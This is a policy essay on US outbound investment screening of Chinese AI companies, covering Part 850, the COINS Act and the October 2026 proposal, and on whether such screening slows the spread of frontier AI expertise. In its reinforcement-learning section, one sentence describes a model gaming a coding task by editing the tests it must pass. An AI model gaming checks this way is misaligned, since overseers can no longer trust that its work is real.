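# Can Outbound Investment Screening Slow the Spread of Frontier AI Expertise Without Cutting Off International Research?

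## How AI expertise moves between countries, and which laws touch each route

Under outbound investment screening, a government forbids its own people and firms to invest in certain foreign companies, or requires them to report such investments. Under the older practice of inbound screening, a government examines foreigners' purchases of domestic companies. The US Treasury Department has run an outbound programme, the Outbound Investment Security Program, since 2 January 2025. It applies to US investments in companies linked to China that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Treasury Department's draft regulations under that Act, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), are open for comment until 7 December 2026.

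Treasury officials worry about the "intangible benefits" that often accompany US investment, as well as the money. The programme's founding regulation, the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), lists these benefits: standing, managerial help, introductions to other investors and to recruits, market access, and easier access to further finance. Some of these can transfer expertise, but others transfer very little. A famous shareholder, for example, helps a start-up raise money without teaching its engineers anything. How far a screening rule can slow the spread of AI expertise depends on what that expertise is and how else it spreads.

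### What the experts know

Frontier AI expertise is the knowledge needed to build and run the most capable AI models, including the part that nobody writes down. The basic recipe for a large language model is public. Developers train a neural network to predict text, using an enormous amount of it, and then train the network further to make it useful (post-training). The hard part is making the choices that the recipe leaves open.

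Choosing training data, for example, means deciding which web pages to keep, how aggressively to remove duplicates, how much computer code and mathematics to include, and whether to save the best material for the end of the run. Small trials help, but the mixture that works best in them may not work best at large scale. Keeping a large run stable is a different skill. A run can last for months, and the model's error may suddenly jump partway through. Engineers then have to choose between going back to a saved copy, skipping the batch of data that seems to have caused the problem, and slowing the model's learning, and a wrong choice wastes days of computing on thousands of chips.

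The chips are also hard to work with. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so engineers split the model and its data across thousands of them, and the whole group tends to wait for the slowest. Hardware failures are routine at that scale. Some of the skill is also specific to the hardware, so an engineer with five years on Nvidia's chips and software has to relearn part of the job on a Chinese alternative. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes an advertisement in which Z.ai, the Beijing developer also called Zhipu, mentions an image model it trained entirely on Chinese chips, perhaps to attract people who can do the same.

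In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Somebody has to design tasks whose scores are hard to cheat, because a coding exercise that rewards passing the tests will also reward a model that edits the tests. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that a lab which copies a stronger model's answers will probably still have to build such tasks and do the reinforcement learning itself. According to the essay, AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments. A researcher who can guess which of twenty ideas will still work at a hundred times the scale saves much of that budget, and this skill is hard to teach.

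### Written and tacit knowledge

Only some of this knowledge is written down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, describes codifiable knowledge as explicit rules and procedures that can easily be recorded in manuals, books and databases. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work or by working beside someone who already can. A technical report may give the settings that worked, but it will seldom list those that failed or describe how an error curve looks shortly before a run collapses. The two kinds also depend on each other, because a reader usually needs some tacit knowledge to apply written instructions to a case the instructions do not quite fit.

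Tacit knowledge moves slowly because an expert has to spend time with the learner, and experts have little time. It is also hard to sell, because a contract can require a company to deliver code but cannot easily require that the buyer's engineers acquire good judgement.

Written knowledge is not always public. A developer's training code and experiment logs are secret, but because they are written down, a thief or a departing employee can copy them in minutes, which is not possible with a colleague's judgement. The boundary between written and unwritten knowledge can also move. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes that language models learn from experts' decisions and explain the reasoning behind them, which experts often struggle to put into words. If this works for AI engineering, some of the knowledge that now moves only with people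 will start to move as text.

### The routes

The easiest route is publication. Researchers post papers, release code, speak at conferences and talk informally while they are there. Epoch AI counts gossip among the ways one lab's innovations reach another, along with job moves and reconstruction from public information. Podcasts and newsletters also spread some of this knowledge. One theme of an older ChinaTalk interview, *What It Takes to Compete in AI*, was how the "secret sauce" of the top labs finds its way into Substack newsletters. Even the news that one lab has made a breakthrough helps its competitors, because they then know it is possible and put people to work on repeating it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record.

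An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public. Releasing one shares the results of its makers' expertise, but not necessarily their methods, so a company can adapt the model without knowing how to train an equally capable one from scratch. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only access to the stronger model, which an ordinary customer account may provide. Epoch AI considers the term "distillation" inaccurate for this practice, but it remains in common use.

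Expertise that isn't written down moves with people, as when an engineer leaves one company for a competitor or a student finishes a doctorate abroad and goes home. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes labour mobility as a central way tacit knowledge travels between organisations, and points to "learning by hiring", in which a firm acquires know-how by recruiting from firms that have it. The decision to move between countries also depends on visas, family and where the interesting work is. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China had few openings at the front of AI research five or ten years ago and now has many.

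Companies also move knowledge across borders. When a company opens a research lab abroad, it trains local staff, some of whom later leave. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes a generation that learned its trade at Microsoft's research lab in China and then went to Shenzhen with "the tacit art of doing research". In a joint venture, two companies set up a third that they own together, where engineers from both may work side by side. An investor can join a start-up's board, advise on strategy and introduce a chief scientist, but a venture capitalist who has never trained a model can teach the start-up little about training one.

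The remaining route is theft, which ranges from departing employees copying files to intruders taking a model's weights from a server.

### What each kind of law covers

Export control laws require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, as does a shipment or transmission out of the country.

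The law treats a release of that kind, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's country of nationality. Permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?* A release can occur without any document changing hands. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, includes reading plans, talking, and hands-on training with controlled equipment among the acts that count.

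Most university research avoids export controls through the fundamental research exclusion. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the controls do not apply to results that researchers intend and are free to publish. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, the team must have accepted no sponsor veto over publication and no limit on its members' citizenship. A short delay to protect a patent does not forfeit the exclusion. The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled technology used to produce them. A professor who shows a foreign student a controlled chip design may need a licence even if the student's own work will appear in a journal. If a company later decides to keep a result proprietary, the result can become subject to export controls again. Much frontier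 AI work is in that position, because the leading developers keep their training methods secret.

Even then, whether anyone needs a licence depends on what the technology is and where it is going. For AI, the US control list concentrates on advanced chips and what it takes to make them. In January 2025, BIS added an entry for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission also removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's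 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule added a control on chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Visa rules determine who may enter, study and work in a country. Research-security rules attach conditions to public research money, such as a duty to disclose foreign funding and posts. Trade-secret law lets a company sue over the taking of confidential information and the government prosecute serious cases. It protects files better than it protects the knowledge in people's heads. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may stop a departing researcher from disclosing specific information, but that the researcher still takes tacit expertise and general insights to the next job.

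Outbound screening applies to deals. Under the US rules, covered transactions include buying equity, making certain loans, building new operations and forming a joint venture, where the foreign company does sensitive work. The rules do not cover knowledge that moves without such a deal. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says that an American may take a job at a Chinese company that receives restricted investment, and that the programme does not cover licensing or consulting contracts unless somebody uses them to evade it. The department's first notice on the subject, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), had already said that it did not intend to cover research collaborations between universities. The notice presented the programme as a response to risks from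 US investment that existing tools did not sufficiently address. The programme covers three of the eight routes in the table, one of them only in part.

| Route | Does US outbound screening reach it? | Other law that touches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and conferences | No | Visa rules for travel; research-security rules for publicly funded work; export control only where the fundamental research exclusion does not apply |
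| Open-weight models | No | Very little once the developer has published the weights |
| Distillation | No | Mainly contract, through developers' terms of use; trade-secret law is a possible but uncertain remedy |
| People changing jobs or returning home | No | Visa rules; trade-secret law and employment contracts; deemed-export rules if the job gives a foreign national access to controlled technology |
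| Company research labs abroad | In part: building a new lab can count, while some transfers from a US parent to a lab it already controls do not | Export control on technology that the parent shares with the lab |
| Joint ventures | Yes, if the venture does sensitive work | Export control on technology that the US partner contributes |
| Investors' help | Yes, if it comes with a covered stake or loan | Export control, if the investor passes on controlled technology |
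| Theft | No | Trade-secret law and criminal law; export control, if the material is controlled |

The entry for distillation may soon be out of date. The blogger White writes in *Eight Days in China*, a travel report, that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in April 2026 to restrict foreign entities from distilling American frontier models. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the US government and American AI companies as clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

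### Two questions that can be tested

Whether outbound screening can slow the spread of expertise without cutting off international research is really two questions, and different evidence bears on each.

One question is whether screening delays dangerous capabilities abroad. The Treasury Department is concerned with military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. Delay means how many months later a rival reaches a given capability with the rule in force than it would have without the rule. Nobody can observe when the rival would have reached it without the rule, so any figure for delay depends on an estimate of that date.

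The delay caused by screening is different from the gap people mean when they call Chinese models "months behind". Suppose a Chinese developer would match an American model in ten months without screening, and takes twelve with it. Screening has delayed the developer by two months. If the American company releases a much better model in the meantime, the gap may widen to a year and a half, but screening still accounts for only two months of it.

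Closing one route may not delay a developer. Suppose a training technique could reach the developer through an investor after three months, a new recruit after four, or a published paper after nine. Blocking the investor delays the developer by one month, and blocking the recruit as well delays it by six. But if the developer cannot get enough chips until the tenth month, blocking both causes no delay. More generally, if the routes deliver the technique after t₁, t₂, … tₙ months and the chips arrive after c months, work can start after max(min(t₁, …, tₙ), c) months. Training then takes more time. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration of how long a lab would need even if it immediately knew how to copy a rival's model.

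The formula holds only if any one route is enough. One route may not be enough for tacit knowledge, since a paper can sit unused until someone who has done the work joins the team. In that case, closing one route also slows transfer through the others. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter aiproem, relays an account of Chinese catch-up that fits this pattern: DeepSeek openly releases a strong base model, and other labs close the remaining gap through post-training once they can get the right inputs.

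The other question is whether screening reduces open research collaboration, meaning joint work that researchers in different countries intend to publish. Joint papers are the easiest to count, but visits, doctoral places and conference attendance matter too. The comparison is again with what would have happened without screening, because collaboration can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a pandemic or a change in visa policy. Cautious researchers or university lawyers can also drop projects that the law allows. A rule that touches few routes might leave collaboration intact simply because it does very little, so intact collaboration is strong evidence in the rule's favour only if the rule also delays the spread of expertise somewhat.

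## How US outbound investment screening works and what it leaves alone

President Biden set up the US programme with Executive Order 14105 of 9 August 2023, using his authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate or prohibit dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The order set the programme's three fields and its one target country, China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. It did not prohibit any deals itself, but directed the Treasury Secretary to write regulations. The Treasury Department issued a first outline the same day, a full draft in June 2024 and the final text in October 2024. Lawyers call the final text Part 850, after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations.

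An emergency of this kind lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Trump renewed this one in August 2025, but a later president could have ended the programme by not renewing it. The COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, removed the need for annual renewal by writing the programme into the Defense Production Act. It also gave the Treasury Department 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new regulations. The proposed rule of October 2026 would put them in a new Part 851. Part 850 governs until the new rules take effect, and they would not apply to earlier deals, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

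Lawyers often call the programme "reverse CFIUS", as in Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). CFIUS is the committee that examines foreign purchases of American companies, deal by deal. The nickname is a little misleading, because the Treasury Department does not normally approve outbound deals in advance. Investors work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rules. They may go ahead with a notifiable deal, but must tell the department within 30 days after closing.

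### The test now in force

Part 850 applies to US persons. These are American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live; entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches; and anyone physically in the United States. Foreign subsidiaries are not US persons, but a US person that holds more than half the votes in a foreign company, or manages a foreign fund as its general partner or investment adviser, must report that entity's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. Basing a fund in Singapore therefore does little to avoid the rules if its manager is in California.

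The investor then checks whether the company receiving the money is a covered foreign person. In the main case, this is a Chinese person or company that does one of the listed kinds of work. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, principal place of business or legal registration is in China, or if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its equity, its votes or the votes on its board. A holding company elsewhere can also be a covered foreign person if it has a stake in Chinese companies doing the listed work and they account for most of its revenue, profit or spending. An example is a Cayman Islands parent whose only business is a laboratory in Beijing.

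The deal also has to be of a type on the list. In Part 850 the Treasury Department included:

- buying equity, or a right that can turn into equity, and later converting such a right;
- lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint a director;
- buying, leasing or building operations in China that the investor knows or plans will do the listed work;
- forming a joint venture with a Chinese person to do that work, wherever the venture is;
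- joining a foreign investment fund as a limited partner (an investor who supplies money and leaves the decisions to the manager), if the fund is likely to invest in these Chinese sectors and then does so.

An investor is liable only for what it knew, but that includes what it had reason to know, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations to Take Effect on January 2, 2025* (2024). In judging this, the Treasury Department considers whether the investor made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". A fund that never asks a robotics start-up what its software does cannot rely on its ignorance. Contractual promises from the start-up help, but they are only one factor.

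### Which AI work counts

Part 850 sorts Chinese AI developers by the purpose of their systems and the amount of computing used to train them, measured in single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. The table compares the current treatment of an investment in each kind of developer with its treatment under the October 2026 proposal.

| What the Chinese company develops | Part 850, now in force | Proposed Part 851 |
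| --- | --- | --- |
| AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Other AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Other AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
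| Any other AI | Outside the rules | Prohibited |

The lowest threshold catches models that were already old when the rule took effect. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The highest threshold missed the best-known Chinese model of its day. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released a week before the rule took effect, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

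6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

V3's training compute was about a third of the 10^25 limit. If computing were the only test, an American fund could have bought a stake in V3's developer and put a partner on its board, as long as it notified the Treasury Department within a month.

Sending the form would not have limited what the partner then told the engineers. Notification gives the government a record of who is investing in what, which may help it write later rules. Notification cannot directly delay a developer, so any direct delay from Part 850 has to come from its prohibition of certain deals.

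### Exceptions

Part 850 exempts some deals that meet every part of the test, including purchases of publicly traded shares and of index and mutual funds. A limited partner's investment in a fund is also exempt if the partner commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the partner's money for restricted deals. This exemption matters to university endowments, which invest largely through funds. An American investor may also buy out all the Chinese owners of a company if the company then stops being a covered foreign person.

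These investors lose the exception for listed shares or funds if they obtain rights over the Chinese company beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. An American may buy shares in a listed Shanghai company, but not if the purchase comes with a board seat. This follows the department's aim, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), of reaching investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits". The rule is broader for private companies and covers a direct purchase of shares even if the buyer never speaks to the management.

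Another exception protects American companies that were already in China. A US parent may continue to support a Chinese subsidiary's ordinary business and may maintain restricted work that the subsidiary was doing before 2 January 2025. The exception does not cover new restricted work.

The Treasury Secretary decides whether the remaining exceptions apply. According to the Treasury Department's public guide to the rules, *Outbound Investment Program*, the Secretary can exempt a deal that is in the national interest, after consulting other departments. The Secretary can also make an exception for certain deals involving people or entities from a partner country that handles the same risks under its own law.

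### What the October 2026 proposal would change

The proposed rule would prohibit investment in any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system", or SI system. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because the Trump administration has adopted the term as its name for the technology. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Rhodium Group interprets the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots and self-driving cars.

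The training-compute thresholds would disappear, which Rhodium Group attributes to officials recognizing that the technology is changing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. V3 shows the problem with a fixed number, but the flat ban is too broad because it treats a company that makes parcel-sorting software the same as one training a frontier model. If screening works by withholding expertise that only some investors have and only some companies can use, most deals in the new category will have little to do with frontier AI.

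Lawyers disagree about how large the change is. Wiley describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered within an unchanged framework. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls the new treatment of AI significantly more restrictive. Wiley is right about the framework, but the outcome changes for every AI deal in the lower half of the table.

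The proposal would extend the rules to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology. Congress required all of these additions except biotechnology, which the Treasury Secretary added under a power in the COINS Act. The Act also named Venezuela "under the Maduro regime", according to Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule*, but Wiley does not list it among the proposal's countries. The proposal would also relax the rules slightly by applying them only to investments above $50,000, according to Wiseman and Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*.

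The proposal would make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving abroad. Under Part 850, a company with its headquarters and registration outside China can escape if Chinese persons own less than half of it and its main business is elsewhere. The proposal would add companies under Chinese "control or direction". Rhodium Group explains that this would include a company whose management a Chinese citizen, business or government body can direct through shares, a contract or other means. A founder in Hangzhou with 20 per cent of the shares and a contractual right to choose the chief executive could bring a Singapore company within the rule. A company's principal place of business would also include the place where it mainly does its work, even if its stated headquarters is elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the department had in mind Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore.

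Americans who work for foreign investors would have more duties. Under Part 850, they must not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for a US person. This means ordering or approving the deal using authority to make or substantially take part in a foreign firm's decisions, which officers and directors typically have. An American partner in a London fund can avoid liability by taking no part in the recommendation, the negotiations, the documents or the vote. The partner currently has no personal duty when the deal is notifiable but not prohibited.

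The proposal would require American executives to notify the Treasury Department of notifiable deals that they knowingly direct. For AI, the flat ban would matter more than this new duty. Nearly every Chinese AI deal would be prohibited, so the London partner would have to step aside from those deals, including many that she may now lead without telling anyone. This requirement to step aside is the closest the proposal comes to regulating a person's expertise. It would keep American investors' judgement out of foreign funds' decisions to buy, although their colleagues could still complete the purchase.

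### Research, licences, jobs and publication

The programme does not cover most exchanges of knowledge, but the legal basis for excluding them varies by activity. An express exclusion is safer than an implied one because it is harder to reinterpret later.

The clearest statement about universities is in the Treasury Department's August 2023 advance notice, which is not legally binding. Treasury said there that it planned to exclude university collaborations and intellectual property licensing, provided the activity contained no element of a covered transaction and was not used to evade the rules. The final regulation, Part 850, has no exception for university research. Collaboration falls outside it only because it is not one of the listed types of transaction. Two universities can share data, train a model together and publish the results without buying shares or setting up a business. If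 they set up a jointly owned company to do the same work, they may have formed a joint venture, and they would have no academic exception to rely on.

Nearly the same is true of licensing, since a company that licenses software to a Beijing developer for a fee acquires no stake in the developer. The department's published guidance gives this reading some support, but guidance is easier to change than a regulation. The current guidance interprets Part 850, so the department would have to reissue or adapt it for Part 851.

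The regulation's only express exception for employment covers shares or share options that an individual receives as pay. The freedom to take the job itself comes from the structure of the rules and from the guidance. An American engineer can therefore join a Chinese laboratory, accept stock options and teach her colleagues anything about training large models that she may lawfully share, while an American fund that bought the same number of shares in that laboratory might be breaking the law.

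Publication is not among the covered deals. The emergency-powers statute behind Part 850 also bars the president from using its powers to restrict exports of publications and similar materials, unless export controls already apply to them.

Under the COINS Act, the Treasury Department must still regulate "certain transactions" with foreign persons in listed technologies, and the October 2026 proposal carries over concepts from the current rules where the Act allows. Under that approach, a jointly written paper would still not count as a transaction. Universities that want an explicit exception have until 7 December 2026 to ask for one.

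### Three cases

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to pay $3 million for 8 per cent of a private AI start-up in Beijing, with a seat on the board. Part 850 could apply because the fund is a US person, the start-up is Chinese, and buying equity is a listed deal. What the rules require depends on the start-up's work. If it trains a small model to answer customers' questions, the fund may invest without notifying the department. If its language model took 10^24 operations, the fund may invest but must notify the department afterwards. If the model took more than 10^25, or if the start-up intends it for military use, the fund may not invest. Under the proposal, the fund may not invest in any of these cases. The board seat makes no difference under either set of rules, although it is the most likely way for know-how to pass.

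In the next case, a US software company plans a research laboratory in Shanghai, with a local subsidiary that will employ 60 people. Part 850 treats this as a covered deal if the company knows or plans that the subsidiary will be a covered foreign person. The subsidiary will be one if it develops AI of a listed kind, even though its American parent owns all of it. A laboratory that will train models above 10^25 operations is prohibited, and one that will train models between 10^23 and 10^25 normally needs a notice. A laboratory working on smaller models for unlisted uses is not restricted and needs no notice. These rules apply even if the laboratory intends to publish everything, because they depend on what it develops. The proposal would prohibit the new laboratory if it developed any AI.

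The result could be different if the company had opened its laboratory in 2019. The current rules exempt money it sends to maintain work that began before 2 January 2025, but not money to start a new line of restricted work. According to Skadden, the COINS Act "largely retains" the existing exceptions, so an established laboratory would probably keep some protection. An American company that already trains researchers in China would then face fewer restrictions than a newcomer, even though its older laboratory may pass on more expertise.

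In the last case, researchers at a US university and a Chinese university develop a method for reading medical scans and publish it together. Neither set of rules restricts the paper. The Chinese researchers then start a company in Shenzhen to sell a product based on the method, and the US university takes 5 per cent of the shares in return for a patent licence. Taking the shares is an equity acquisition, and the university's educational purpose does not exempt it. Part 850 still does not cover the deal if the company trains only a small model for an unlisted use, but the university has to file a notice if the training uses more than 10^23 operations.

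Under the proposal, the university could not take the shares if they were worth more than $50,000. Their value may be hard to establish for a company with no sales and no other investors. The university could instead license the patent for royalties, as long as the arrangement was not meant to evade the rules. The company would still receive the same patent and probably the same help from the inventors, so the flat ban would affect the university's form of payment more than the company's access to knowledge.

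Suppose the founders register the company in Singapore, do most of its work there and give Chinese shareholders 40 per cent. The company would ordinarily fall outside Part 850, whose ownership threshold is half. Under the proposal, the university would also have to find out whether anyone in China can direct the management, perhaps through a shareholders' agreement it has never seen. Such questions are more familiar to a venture fund than to a university used to asking whether research is publishable. The professors would need to ask them too, because any professor who takes founder's shares while in the United States is a US person.

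### The record so far

In the programme's first 21 months or so, the Treasury Department received about 100 notifications. They came from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individual investors, and covered semiconductor and AI deals. Quantum deals do not appear because the current rules prohibit nearly all of them. The count is a poor measure of the programme's effect because it leaves out deals that investors abandoned because the rules prohibited them, and deals they should have reported but did not. It also depends on how much American investors wanted to invest in these companies in the first place.

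Enforcement began early but has produced few public results. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) described Treasury as already pursuing possible violations in May 2025. Treasury imposed its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

Amidi, LLC paid the penalty, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a news report based on the Treasury Department's announcement. Amidi is the parent of the business behind Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controls invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify the department, which found the deal through its own monitoring.

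The penalty was more than twice the investment. Under the Treasury Department's *Inflation Adjustment to Maximum Civil Monetary Penalty*, the maximum in January 2025 was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, so Amidi paid a little over half the maximum for failing to file a form. If it had filed the form, the investment and any advice and introductions that came with it would have been lawful. Under the proposed rule, Amidi would have had to take all reasonable steps to stop the investment, because Noematrix develops AI and the stake exceeded $50,000.

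An accelerator could plausibly provide intangible benefits, because it advises start-ups and introduces them to customers and investors. However, the department's case concerned the notice, and the department did not claim that Noematrix had learned anything from Amidi.

Wider rules will need more people to enforce them. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the department asked for less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven more civilians, according to Skadden. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that he expected the new rules to be "more enforcement-minded". With a staff of that size, the department will still depend heavily on investors and their lawyers to apply the test. The proposal would at least make the test easier to apply for AI, because investors would no longer have to find out how many operations a Chinese company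 had used to train its model.

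## The case for screening investment and leaving research alone

Most defenders of outbound screening accept that it covers only a few of the ways AI expertise spreads. They see this as an advantage, because the programme can stop one useful kind of help without interfering with laboratories, journals or visas. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), Biden administration officials applied the phrase "small yard, high fence" to investment. The yard is the technologies the government protects, and the height of the fence is how strictly it protects them. The officials would ban a small group of deals, require notice of some others, and leave most investment in China alone.

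The argument has five steps, and several depend on disputed facts.

| Step | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Export controls cover goods, software and listed technology, but not an investor's general advice or contacts | The text of the law |
| American investors give Chinese companies this kind of help | Evidence about what investors do after a deal |
| The help matters most to young companies, which cannot easily get it elsewhere | Evidence about how start-ups grow and who else could help them |
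| A government can police a deal more easily than a conversation | Experience of enforcement |
| Banning the deal therefore removes some transfer of know-how at little cost to science | All of the above, and evidence about how researchers react to restrictions |

### The gap in export controls

Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worked on investment policy in government. In *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, Kilcrease (2024) uses a chip factory to explain the gap. The factory's owners need technical knowledge, which export controls can cover, but they also have to manage complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and find a strategy for a very competitive market. Kilcrease thinks American firms are especially good at these other tasks and that export controls could never sensibly cover them. She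 calls investment that brings such help "smart money".

The political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2022) had made the same distinction before the Senate Banking Committee. She said that export controls can stop American technology from reaching a Chinese company, but that venture capital and other active investment can still bring the company intangible benefits.

The gap is probably wider in AI than in chips, because an investor who knows how to keep a training run stable often wouldn't need a licence to explain it to a start-up. Kilcrease adds that some emerging technologies are too immature for export controls, because nobody yet knows all their uses. An investment rule can cover companies in such a field before officials are ready to list particular techniques.

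Most of the help Kilcrease describes, however, is not frontier AI expertise. If screening slows the spread of that expertise, it will probably do so indirectly. For example, a start-up without the right introduction might hire a weaker chief scientist or run out of money before its engineers have learned much.

### Help for young companies

Treasury officials under both presidents have relied on the argument that American investors give companies help as well as money. The Treasury Department wrote in 2024 that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone". Its October 2026 proposal again refers to the intangible benefits that "help companies succeed". One official on the White House call said that venture capitalists, for example, introduce a company to experts and connect it with other companies they have invested in.

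The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined five American venture capital firms. It called "know-how and networks" the greatest assets venture capitalists offer. According to the committee, the firms gave Chinese AI and chip companies expertise, global contacts, a better reputation and access to foreign talent.

Such help should matter most early in a company's life. Kilcrease quotes a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that early venture investment especially can bring coaching, name recognition and contacts. Young technology companies often fail, so an introduction to a first large customer may decide whether one survives. A large listed company already has customers and experienced managers, and someone who buys its shares on an exchange seldom speaks to those managers. The White House officials gave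 a similar reason for leaving out passive purchases of listed shares.

Banning the stake also removes much of the investor's reason to help. The current rules generally allow an American to advise a Chinese start-up for a fee, but a paid adviser has less reason to make an effort than a part-owner. Suppose a fund pays $3 million for 8 per cent of a start-up. If the start-up's value then grows tenfold and later investors do not dilute the fund's share, the fund gains $27 million. A partner who hopes for that gain has a good reason to spend several evenings persuading a talented researcher to join. One of the White House officials described the policy's target as financial incentives "tied to some type of intangible benefit".

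It is a question of fact whether American funds do this for Chinese AI companies, and do it better than Chinese funds. Kilcrease acknowledges that most investors in China's AI start-ups are Chinese. The Select Committee asks whether China could have built world-class AI and chip industries without the American investments, but a list of what five firms provided cannot show whether it could, because the Chinese companies might have found similar help at home.

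### Policing a deal and policing a conversation

Investments are easier to regulate than conversations between engineers. Two engineers can exchange a useful idea without leaving a record, and to restrict that exchange, the government has to learn that it happened and decide whether the idea was controlled technology. An investment has a named buyer and seller, a price, a closing date, and usually lawyers who keep the documents. The Treasury Department can fine the buyer or force it to sell.

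Kilcrease therefore favours bright-line bans, in which the government defines the forbidden deals and investors check their own plans against the definition. Officials can then spend their time on guidance and enforcement instead of examining every deal. She considers a list of named Chinese companies useful but insufficient, because the government must notice a company before listing it, and many start-ups are hard to notice. A listed company can also evade the restriction through subsidiaries and shell companies.

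The Amidi penalty supports this step of the argument because the Treasury Department found even that small deal through its own monitoring. But Rhodium Group writes that the department struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus after the start-up had moved to Singapore. Officials could identify both parties, but they had to show that Manus counted as Chinese.

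### Why sparing universities counts as a merit

A summary by the law firm Dechert lists university research collaborations among the programme's planned exclusions, along with licensing, bank lending, payment services and underwriting. These activities do not normally give Americans a lasting stake in a Chinese company's success, so the argument about investors' incentives does not apply to them.

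Kilcrease's general principles also support leaving universities out. She wants the rules to focus on the riskiest deals and avoid duplicating other laws, and universities are already subject to export controls, visa rules and conditions on research funding. A jointly published paper is also available to American laboratories, whereas an investor's introductions mainly benefit one company. If a rule ended such a collaboration, the American researchers would lose their Chinese colleagues' contribution.

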